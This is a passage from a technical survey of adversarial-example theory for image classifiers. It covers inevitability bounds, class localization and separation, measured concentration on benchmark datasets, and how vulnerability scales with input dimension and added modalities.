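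This argument covers many more spaces because it doesn't need an isoperimetric inequality. Mahloujifar and colleagues list spheres, balls, cubes, Gaussian data and any input whose parts are statistically independent. In these spaces, the change needed is on the order of 1/√n of the space's width. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives figures for strings of n random bits. An attacker who flips about 1.17√n bits can raise a 1% error rate to 50%, and 2.34√n flips raise it to 99%. For 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips.

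*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes the assumption closest to real pictures, which is that a generator produces each picture from d independent, normally distributed numbers. These numbers might control things like lighting or the shape of an object. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving the numbers by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t. If no class makes up more than half of the data, an attacker who can change each picture by up to 2L can change the classifier's answer on more than 80% of pictures. After rescaling, a typical picture has a norm of about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of that norm when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

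The relevant dimension is d, not the number of pixels, so a sharper camera doesn't change the limit unless the scene can vary in more ways. Current classifiers also fall far short of this limit. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10 and calculated that changes of at most 10% of a picture's norm must be enough to fool a classifier on a quarter of the pictures. Changes of 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained network on a quarter. Most of that fiftyfold gap must come from training or architecture rather than this theorem.

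### What counts as an adversarial example

These theorems use different definitions of a successful attack, so they do not all prove the same thing. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions. Under "prediction change", the attacker succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. Under "corrupted instance", the new answer must differ from the correct label of the original input. Under "error region", the new answer must differ from the correct label of the altered input.

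The half-sphere shows why the choice of definition matters. Suppose the correct labels are "north" and "south", and a classifier gets every point right. In 3,072 dimensions, almost every northern point lies within 0.1 of the equator, so a small step can change both the classifier's answer and the correct label. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, that step is a successful attack, which makes the perfect classifier almost completely vulnerable. Under the error-region definition, its robust error is zero.

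Shafahi and colleagues count a perturbed input as adversarial if the classifier's answer differs from the original input's class, and Fawzi and colleagues do so if the prediction changes, so their theorems apply even to perfect classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues require the classifier to be wrong about the perturbed input itself. They prove that an imperfect classifier has such errors near almost every input. This is more alarming because the answers really are wrong, but their theorems don't constrain a perfect classifier.

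For photographs, the definitions usually agree, because a change too faint to notice should not turn a cat into a dog. If the original answer was right, a changed answer is therefore wrong. In other settings, the definitions can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues consider rules that answer "yes" when every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the correct list has 2 bits and the learned list has 20. On random inputs, changing the learned rule's answer takes 10 flips on average, but causing an actual mistake takes at most 3. Measuring robustness by changed predictions therefore makes the rule look more than three times as robust as it is.

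All three definitions concern only whether a damaging change exists. Finding it may be much harder, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that this difficulty could protect a system in practice.

### What an added modality would do

If the theorems applied, adding a second modality with n₂ values to a first with n₁ would raise n from n₁ to n₁ + n₂. On the sphere with V_c = 1 and ε = 0.1, going from 100 values to 200 would raise the guaranteed vulnerable share from 62% to 77%. Gilmer and colleagues' limit on the distance to the nearest mistake would also shrink, as 1/√n for a given error rate. But a useful modality lowers the error rate, which raises the limit. If n doubles, an error rate of 1% must fall to about 0.05% to keep the limit unchanged.

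This is consistent with the ignore-the-channel argument, by which an extra channel cannot raise the lowest achievable robust error, because the attacker's total budget grows with the added channel. Suppose we add a depth map with 1,024 values to a 32 by 32 colour picture, keep U_c at 1, and allow the attacker a typical change of 0.01 per value. The cube bound rises from 89% to 93%, but the total ℓ2 budget also rises, from 0.55 to 0.64. The attacker can use all of it on the picture, so a model that ignores the depth map faces a stronger attack than before.

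If the total budget stays at 0.55, the bound stays at 89%, and it cannot rise for other classes either. Averaging the joint density of picture and depth over all depth maps gives the density of the picture alone, so the highest joint density is at least as high as the highest density for the picture. Adding a modality therefore never lowers U_c, and a larger U_c weakens the bound. The theorems support the claim that more inputs mean more vulnerability only if the attacker's total budget grows with the input.

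### The assumption of a bounded class density

Inevitability results always depend on assumptions, and *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) suggests using them as a guide to what a designer could change. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube. Their theorem does not cover a classifier that may answer "don't know", though an attacker can still push inputs into the "don't know" region and make the system useless. A designer can also compress inputs to fewer dimensions, which helps if the compression preserves accuracy and does not make the classes much denser.

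The argument depends most on the assumption that the class density, U_c or V_c, stays bounded as n grows, which is much stronger than it sounds. If the pictures in a class have 3,072 values and each value covers only 99% of its possible range, the class fits into 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube, about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. U_c is then at least about 26 trillion, and the bound no longer guarantees anything at ε = 1.

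Larger pictures do not restore the guarantee. If a class fits into a share e^(−λn) of the cube, then U_c is at least e^(λn), and by the formula of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues the vulnerable share that the theorem can guarantee is at most

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ))

When the mean squared change γ is below λ/π, the exponential term grows with n, so the bound becomes less informative as pictures get larger. In the 99% example, λ is about 0.01, and the attacker needs a typical change of about 14 brightness steps per value before high dimension starts to help. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly related, so the classes are confined far more tightly than in this example. Related modalities have the same effect, because a depth map that largely follows from the photograph adds many values but gives the class little new room to spread.

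Shafahi and colleagues address the extreme case in which a class lies on a thin surface with no volume and U_c is infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every picture and applying the theorem to the noisy pictures. The noise gives the class some volume and makes U_c finite, but the thickened surface can still fill an exponentially small share of the cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere argument probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

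Human vision is another reason to doubt that natural pictures meet the assumption. The theorems for perfect classifiers apply to anything that assigns labels, including a person. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that either tiny changes can make people misjudge most pictures, or a smooth generator with a very large d cannot describe natural pictures.

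## Do real data meet the conditions of those theorems?

The image datasets that researchers have measured do not meet those conditions. Each class fills such a tiny part of the space of possible images that the inevitability bound guarantees nothing. Images of different classes also seem to lie far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. The evidence for this separation is better for small images than for large ones, and even if such a classifier exists, there may be no training method that can find it.

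### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all of its probability (at least 1 − δ) sits in a set with a volume of at most C·exp(−nε). Here n is the input dimension, ε is the attacker's ℓ2 budget, δ is the classifier's robust error, and C is the volume of the region the classifier labels as that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class must be localized, with Kδ in place of δ. Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues introduced the word "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

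The proof relies on the fact that a high-dimensional shape has nearly all its volume close to its surface. Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and assume that no data lie within ε of its surface.

1. If the robust error is at most δ overall, it is at most δ for some class, say "cat".
2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat". A cat picture is safe only if everything within ε of it is also in A, so at least 1 − δ of the cat pictures lie in the core of A, more than ε below its surface.
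3. Adding a ball of radius ε to every point of the core gives a shape that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the nth root of this shape's volume is at least the nth root of the core's volume plus the nth root of the small ball's. Since A fits inside the unit ball, the core's volume is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of A, which is less than exp(−nε) times.

For 32 by 32 colour pictures, a common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, or 1.8% of the radius of a ball that contains every possible picture. At that budget, the core fills less than one part in 10²⁴ of the "cat" region, and a robust classifier needs nearly all cat pictures to lie in that core.

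This condition is weaker than it sounds. If 95% of the pictures show dogs, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a robust error of 5%. Its "dog" region is the whole ball, so the theorem requires only that dog pictures lie away from the edge, which Pal and colleagues had already assumed.

Localization alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because cats and dogs could share the same tiny region, so the second theorem adds a condition on distance. A distribution is strongly localized if each class k has a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of the class, and at most γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns the label k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except for points that are also within ε of another class's set. If a cat picture lies in the cat set and more than 2ε from every other set, an attacker who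 moves it by at most ε leaves it within ε of the cat set and more than ε from the others, so the label stays "cat".

The construction uses only distances, not the volume of the sets. A gap of ε cannot be enough in general, because by the pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues, an attacker may be able to force an error on two pictures up to 2ε apart. Pal and colleagues suspect that a gap of ε might be enough and that the factor of 2 comes from their method of proof.

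### A sphere on which the bound is empty

Pal and colleagues return to the sphere of radius 1 to show why the inevitability bound need not constrain localized data. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, measured along the surface, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all the area of a small cap is near its rim, so class 1 must be extremely dense around P to have as many points near the centre as near the rim. Its highest density, V_c, is infinite, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for class 1. Their theorem does not cover class 2 either, because the classifier gives that label to more than half of the sphere.

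Pal and colleagues put the classifier's boundary at the rim of the cap. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can then push a tenth of class 1 across it, but almost none of class 2. If the classes are equally common, the robust error is about 5% at that budget and reaches 50% at a budget of 0.1, when every point in class 1 is vulnerable.

A boundary farther from P would make the classifier much harder to attack, because nearly all of class 2 lies about a quarter of the way round the sphere from P. If the sphere has 100 dimensions and the boundary is 0.5 from P, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.4 to move any point of class 1 across the boundary. A change of 0.4 is enough to reach the boundary from fewer than one in a billion points of class 2. High dimension makes the classifier safer here, although it made classifiers more vulnerable when the classes were evenly spread.

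The theorem is consistent with the earlier ones, which hold for data that are spread out enough. It does not give a general method for finding the robust classifier.

### How much does concentration explain?

Whether photographs behave like the packed cap or the evenly covered sphere has to be measured. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for the placement of a classifier's mistakes that leaves the fewest pictures within an attacker's reach of them. Suppose a classifier must get 5% of pictures wrong. Concentration makes a high robust error inevitable if an attacker can reach those mistakes from nearly every other picture no matter where the mistakes lie, but not if they can sit in a region that few other pictures are close to.

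One study searched for a region of mistakes that grows little when it is expanded by the attacker's budget. It drew boxes around dense clusters of training pictures, treated everything outside the boxes as the mistakes, and counted how many test pictures lay within the attacker's budget of that region. On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a region containing 5.94% of the pictures grew to contain 18.13%. This is an upper limit on the damage that concentration alone must cause, since a better search might find a region that grows less.

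Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared Mądry and colleagues' network with regions of about the same clean error. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust error was 52.96%, while the region grew only to 29.21%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were much closer, at 10.70% and 8.28%, so the network seemed to be near the limit. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

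A better search soon lowered the estimates. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space contains every picture whose weighted sum of pixel values passes a threshold. They looked for weights that make this sum vary much more between real pictures than an attacker can change it. For 784 independent Gaussian values, where the right answer is known to be 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. The box method found no region that left any point out of the attacker's reach.

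| Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Mistakes before attack | Within reach, box search | Within reach, half-space search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 5–6% | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 5–9% | 10.17% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

With the new estimate, concentration accounts for about one percentage point of extra error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and less on MNIST. The apparent limit on MNIST came from a weak search.

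An attacker could push almost every picture made of the independent random pixels discussed earlier past a brightness threshold. But real photographs vary a lot in overall brightness, so the same attack probably pushes few of them past it.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows that for two Gaussian clusters, the best half-space for a classifier's mistakes lies on the far side of one cluster, where every point is easy to classify. However, a real classifier would not make its mistakes there, since real mistakes tend to fall on ambiguous pictures. Zhang and Evans measured ambiguity with labels that several people had given to each CIFAR-10 test picture. Their score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same different label. The average was below 0.1 for all the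 test pictures and between 0.17 and 0.23 for the mistakes of the leading robust models.

They then searched only for regions with a score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, this lowered the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%, and the leading RobustBench entry of April 2026 reached 73.71%, roughly halfway from 66% to the 82% limit. That limit applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are as ambiguous as those of current models.

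### How much room image classes take up

These estimates all use pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied larger pictures and measured localization directly, by estimating the volume of each class. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), with a separate class for each kind of seed, dish or generator. They reduced every picture to several sizes, so the input dimension changed while the content stayed the same.

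For each class, they found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They then fitted a box around all the pictures in the class, with its sides along those directions. The localization rate is λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n, where n is the number of dimensions and the cube of all possible pictures has a volume of 1. The typical side of the box is then e^(−λ).

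| Localization rate λ | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

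The typical side of a VegSeed box shrinks from 45% of the full pixel range at 32 by 32 pixels to about 5% at 96 by 96. The box's volume would fall exponentially with n even if the side stayed constant, and because the side shrinks, the volume falls faster than that.

At these rates, the inevitability bound becomes meaningless. High dimension strengthens the bound only when the mean squared change per value exceeds λ/π. For the average VegSeed class, that means changing a typical value by about half of its full range at 32 by 32, and by 96% at 96 by 96. The attacks in the same study typically needed changes of 0.1% to 1%, for which the formula gives a vulnerable share far below zero.

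The estimate has several weaknesses. A box in n directions needs more than n pictures, or some of its sides have zero length. A 96 by 96 colour picture has 27,648 values, each adding a direction, but VegSeed has only 300 pictures per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that the results represent the true class.

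The number of pictures per dimension also falls, from about ten at 32 by 32 to just over one at 96 by 96, which artificially shrinks the box. For pure random noise, a standard result on sample covariance implies that this drop alone would raise λ by about 0.4. The VegSeed rate rose by 2.1, so the drop probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Its effect could be larger than 0.4, though, because a hundred versions of one photograph are far from independent.

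The shape of the box causes an error in the other direction. The box has to include every outlier, and much of it may be empty, so the pictures take up less room than the box does. The bound fails by such a wide margin that correcting moderate errors in λ would not make it hold.

At 96 by 96, the rate is 2.31 for all VegSeed classes together and 2.91 for the average class, so most of the localization comes from what all seed pictures share as photographs and does not help to tell one seed from another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are separated, a test they consider generally intractable for real images. They also found that trained networks became easier to fool as the pictures grew, even though the rate rose.

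### Are the classes far enough apart?

Pal and colleagues expect natural images to be well separated, because a small change does not turn a dog into a cat. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) supports this with measurements from four datasets of small images. It reports the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, these distances were three to seven times the usual attack budget ε, more than the 2ε that the second theorem needs. In MNIST, the closest two training digits with different labels were 0.737 apart, and the budget was 0.1.

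Such a test covers only the pictures in the dataset, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. The distances from test pictures to training pictures were also more than 2ε in all four datasets, which offers some reassurance. Pal and colleagues applied their second theorem to the CIFAR-10 test set in a similar way. They warn that their result for those pictures may not hold for the distribution they were drawn from.

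If the classes are this far apart, vulnerability must come mainly from training and network design. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) calculates the lowest loss that any classifier could achieve on CIFAR-10 under attack, and finds it is zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. At a budget of 1.0, an adversarially trained network reached almost zero loss on its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images was just above 50%. At 2.0, that accuracy was below 50%. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends these calculations to the lowest error rate with any number of classes, by finding groups of examples that an attacker can make indistinguishable.

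A better training method may not always close the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class problems, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns to classify clean data perfectly in all of them, yet every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family. In these problems, one input value reveals the label, but an attacker can set it to zero with a small change. The other values also determine the label and are harder to disturb, but the rule linking them to the label is drawn from so many possibilities that the training examples do not reveal it. The theorem shows that a robust classifier is not always learnable even when the classes are far apart, but whether photographs resemble these problems is an open question.

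### What an added modality does to the gap

Pal and colleagues do not discuss modalities, but the effect of adding one follows from their definitions. The argument is a derivation, and the distances in it are invented. Suppose each input consists of a picture x₁ and a sound x₂, measured on a common scale, and each class k lies in a set Sₖ of the joint space. The squared distance between two inputs is the sum of the squared distances in each channel:

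‖(x₁, x₂) − (x₁′, x₂′)‖² = ‖x₁ − x₁′‖² + ‖x₂ − x₂′‖²

The second term cannot be negative, so adding the sound cannot bring two inputs closer together. If cats and dogs are always at least d₁ apart in their pictures and d₂ apart in their sounds, they are at least √(d₁² + d₂²) apart in the joint space. With d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 4, the minimum distance grows from 3 to at least 5. By the second theorem, some classifier resists any total change below 2.5, compared with 1.5 for pictures alone. If the sounds are useless, d₂ is zero and the limit stays at 1.5.

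The gap between classes can be wide in the joint input even if neither channel has a gap on its own. Suppose the task is to decide whether a voice belongs to the face on the screen. Every face and every voice can occur in both classes, so neither channel is useful alone. But a matching pair and a mismatched pair with the same face are as far apart as their two voices.

Agreement between modalities also makes the data more localized. Suppose again that a 32 by 32 colour picture comes with a depth map of 1,024 values, and that the picture predicts each depth value to within 0.05 either way. Each depth value then multiplies the volume of the class by at most 0.1, which is a rate of at least 2.30 per value. If the pictures alone have a rate of 0.80, the joint rate is at least (3,072 × 0.80 + 1,024 × 2.30)/4,096, or about 1.18. If the depth values varied freely over their range, the joint rate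 would fall to 0.60, although the volume would be the same as for the pictures alone. Agreement therefore weakens the inevitability bound, but only the gap between classes makes a robust classifier possible.

The attacker's budget may grow as well. With separate budgets of ε₁ for the picture and ε₂ for the sound, the largest total change is √(ε₁² + ε₂²). Adding a second camera that always produces an exact copy of the first camera's picture multiplies the gap by √2. But if the attacker can change each picture by the full ε, the total budget also grows by a factor of √2, so the ratio of gap to budget stays the same.

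Adding a channel with a small gap and a large attack budget can void the second theorem's guarantee even when a robust classifier still exists. Suppose d₁ = 3 and ε₁ = 1, so the pictures alone are safe, and the added sound has d₂ = 1 and ε₂ = 2. Half of the joint gap may be as little as 1.58, which is less than the total budget of 2.24, so the theorem no longer guarantees a robust classifier. One still exists, because a classifier can ignore the sound and the attacker cannot use the sound budget on the picture. The added channel is a real danger if, as in the earlier depth-map example, a single budget grows with the input and the attacker can use all of it on the picture.

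A wider gap also helps only if training finds a classifier that uses it. A new channel could act like the revealing value in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. If the channel predicts the label almost perfectly on clean data but an attacker can easily erase it, a network can reach high clean accuracy by relying on it. Ordinary training then does little to make the network learn the more robust rule from the other channels.

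## Why do trained networks become easier to fool as inputs grow?

Trained networks usually become easier to fool as their inputs grow, in the sense that an attacker can succeed with a smaller change to each value. The networks' random starting weights explain this better than the geometric theorems, which do not apply because image classes are too localized. These weights make the networks sensitive to many small changes that add up, and ordinary training does not remove that sensitivity. The total change an attacker needs often grows with the input even while the change per value shrinks, so how serious the effect looks depends on which one is measured.

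### From gradients to damage

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) start from the intuition that a sharper photograph should be easier to classify. If sharper photographs make a classifier more vulnerable, the fault is probably in the classifier.

Their argument uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∂L/∂x. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about g·δ, which is each value's gradient times its change, added up. An attacker with budget ε picks the δ that makes this sum largest:

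max over δ of [L(x + δ) − L(x)] ≈ ε‖g‖*

The star marks the dual norm, which depends on how the budget is measured. It is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for an ℓ∞ budget, and the gradient's ordinary length for an ℓ2 budget. If the gradient is (3, −4), an ℓ∞ attacker raises the loss by 7ε and an ℓ2 attacker by 5ε.

Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size because its effects mostly cancel. Suppose a picture has 150,528 values with equally large gradients. Changing each value by +ε or −ε at random typically changes the loss by √150,528, or about 388, times the effect of changing a single value. An attacker who matches every sign to the gradient gets 150,528 times the single-value effect.

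This is only a first-order approximation, so it may not hold for larger changes. To check it, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences, each at several strengths. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever defence they had used, even though the attacks took many steps.

### Where the square root comes from

Consider a single neuron that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds the results. Engineers normally start training from random weights with a variance of 1/d, so that the neuron's output has the same typical size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√d. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by

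ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) ≈ ε·d·(1/√d) = ε√d

apart from a constant factor of about 0.8. Each weight shrinks as inputs are added, but not fast enough to offset their number. The linear argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the damage is εmn, gave growth in proportion to the number of inputs because it held the average weight m fixed. With the usual starting weights, going from a 32 by 32 colour picture to a 224 by 224 one multiplies the damage by 7, not 49.

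The same rule holds for an ℓ2 budget if the typical change per value stays constant, because the budget then grows as √d. If the total ℓ2 budget stays fixed, the rule predicts no growth, because the neuron's gradient has a length of about 1 for any number of inputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the rule also holds, at the start of training, for deep networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. A larger layer creates more paths from input to output, but its weights start out smaller, and the two effects cancel. The length of the output's gradient therefore does not depend on the input dimension or the arrangement of layers.

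To remove the dependence on input size, the gradient for each input value would have to shrink as 1/d, where d is the number of input values. Starting from smaller weights does not achieve this in a deep network, because the signal fades before it reaches the output. Averaging neighbouring values does reduce the gradients, because the averaging weights do not follow the usual rule for setting starting weights. The theorems do not cover residual networks, a common design with shortcuts between layers, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

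### Two channels

With two channels and a separate budget for each, the attacker can choose the two changes independently, so the damage adds:

increase in loss ≈ ε₁‖∂L/∂x₁‖* + ε₂‖∂L/∂x₂‖*

This sum describes a fixed network. A network built for two channels has different weights on the first channel than a network built for that channel alone, so adding a channel may shrink the first term.

The table shows the largest first-order change in the output for a 224 by 224 colour picture (150,528 values) and a depth map (50,176 values), relative to a network that takes only the colour picture. The budget per value is the same throughout. The figures are calculated from the starting weights, so they describe untrained networks.

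| Design | Attack on colour | Attack on depth | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour picture only | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Raw inputs joined | 0.87 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| Separate encoders with equally many features | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.12 |

Adding depth to a colour picture weakens an attack on the colour values alone, because the network's sensitivity is split between colour and depth. An attack on both becomes stronger. When the raw inputs are joined, the increase is 15%, which matches the √d rule for a third more input values.

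The rule for individual values relies on every value reaching the output through the same pattern of layer sizes. Separate encoders break this symmetry, because a depth value here enters a smaller first layer than a colour value does. If the two encoders supply equally many features, each channel receives half of the squared gradient, however many values it contains. Each depth value is then about 1.7 times as influential as each colour value.

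The imbalance is larger for a small sensor. If a touch sensor with 100 readings were joined to the colour picture in this way, its gradient per reading would be about 39 times as large as the picture's gradient per value. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget could do as much damage through those 100 readings as through the whole picture. If the attacker could instead change each reading or picture value by up to the same small amount, the picture would still be by far the better target.

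These figures do not measure how often either network would be wrong. An attack succeeds only if it moves the output past the decision boundary, and a useful second channel may move correct answers farther from that boundary. Training also changes the weights, so an experiment is needed to determine whether the √d rule still holds after the first steps of training.

### Enlarged pictures that contain nothing new

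Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel, which adds input values but no information. They then trained convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters.

After ordinary training, the summed gradient on test pictures still grew linearly with √d, and networks with larger inputs were easier to fool, although clean accuracy did not depend on picture size. The attacks were limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness step, so the result is mainly evidence about small attacks, where the first-order argument is most reliable.

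Adversarial training made vulnerability depend less on image size, and strong enough training removed the dependence. Clean accuracy hardly changed at first, but began to fall at about the strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared. For any given clean accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about as vulnerable on larger images as on 32-by-32 ones.

A theorem in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* explains why this is possible. Shafahi and colleagues replace every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of identical pixels. They prove that an ℓ2 change of ε is enough to fool every possible classifier on a given share of the original digits if and only if a change of bε is enough to fool every possible classifier on the same share of the enlarged digits.

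Enlarging the digits does not worsen the best achievable robustness, because a classifier for large digits can average each b×b block back into one pixel and then use a classifier for small digits. Averaging reduces an attack of ℓ2 size bε to one of at most ε, so the large classifier withstands attacks b times as large as the small one does. Conversely, an attacker can copy any successful change to a small digit into the blocks of the large one, which multiplies its ℓ2 size by b. The change needed per pixel is therefore the same at every size.

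Ordinary training did not produce such classifiers. When Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on digits of different sizes, those for larger digits were far more vulnerable, even measured by the total ℓ2 change, which is worse than the √d rule predicts. After adversarial training, a network for 56 by 56 digits withstood changes about twice as large as one for 28 by 28 digits did, and doubling the side length again doubled the change the network withstood, as the theorem allows.

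Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have the same number of classes and almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity rather than dimension, because neighbouring pixels are less alike in CIFAR-10 and its classes are more varied. But the two sets of pictures pose different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one property.

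Larger photographs normally contain new detail, unlike images enlarged by copying pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this case with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into 12 classes, at 256 by 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way as it had with copied pixels. But adversarial training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so shrinking the images did not improve the defence.

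### Photographs from 64 to 400 pixels

The June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues is the broadest test of resolution so far. They reduced the VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways, making 192 networks in total: on clean pictures, on JPEG-compressed pictures, on pictures with the noise filtered out, and by adversarial training.

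Robustness was measured by searching for the smallest change that would fool each network on each picture it classified correctly, then taking the mean squared change per value that was enough for 90% of those pictures. For the most robust network at each image size, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels. The same trend appeared at other success rates.

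The total change can stay constant or grow even when the change per value falls, because larger pictures have more values. The total ℓ2 change is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of values. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the total stays constant if the mean squared change falls 39-fold. The table converts the measurements and compares them with the two rules above.

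| From 64 to 400 pixels per side | Mean squared change needed | Total ℓ2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier, copied pixels | unchanged | 6.25 times larger |
| √d rule | 39 times smaller | unchanged |
| Food-30, most robust network at each size | 5.6 times smaller | 2.6 times larger |
| VegSeed, most robust network at each size | 15 times smaller | 1.6 times larger |
| ResynthDB, most robust network at each size | 22 times smaller | 1.3 times larger |
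| VegSeed, ordinary CLIP | 10 times smaller | 2.0 times larger |
| Food-30, ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.8 times smaller | 2.2 times larger |
| ResynthDB, ordinary ResNet-50 | 132 times smaller | 1.8 times smaller |

Most of these networks fall between the two rules, gaining some but not all of the protection that larger pictures could offer. An attacker with a fixed budget per value does better on larger pictures, while one with a fixed total ℓ2 budget usually does worse. The ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image network, is an exception. On ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which AI generator made a picture, its larger version was easier to fool by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a task depends on weak cues.

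The trend in the CLIP row cannot come from a larger network input. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the study used its image encoder with a small classifier on top. The encoder accepts only 224 by 224 pictures, so every picture was first resized to those dimensions. One possible cause of the trend is that an attacker altering a 64 by 64 picture can produce only smooth patterns after enlargement, whereas a 400 by 400 picture leaves room for finer ones.

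The typical change per value in that row is also extremely small, falling from about a third of a brightness step to a tenth. An attacker who has to save the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format cannot change values by a fraction of a step, and would have to change a small share of them by whole steps instead.

How a network was trained sometimes mattered more than its input resolution. On Food-30, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 pixels took a mean squared change about four times as large as fooling the ordinary ResNet-50 at 64 pixels. Higher-resolution networks also tended to be more accurate on unaltered images, so they could still be right more often when the perturbations were very small.

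Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer. Averaged over the possible targets, these needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, or at most twice the change in ℓ2 terms. From 64 to 400 pixels, the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30, but ended slightly higher on ResynthDB. Under their theorem, the relative extra change needed to reach a chosen target should vanish as dimension grows. However, the theorem assumes a bounded class density, which their own localization measurements rule out for these pictures.

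The study does not establish what causes the trend. Changing the resolution affects the geometry of the input space, the structure of the images and the design of the networks, and any of these could be the cause.

### Directions that the data do not use

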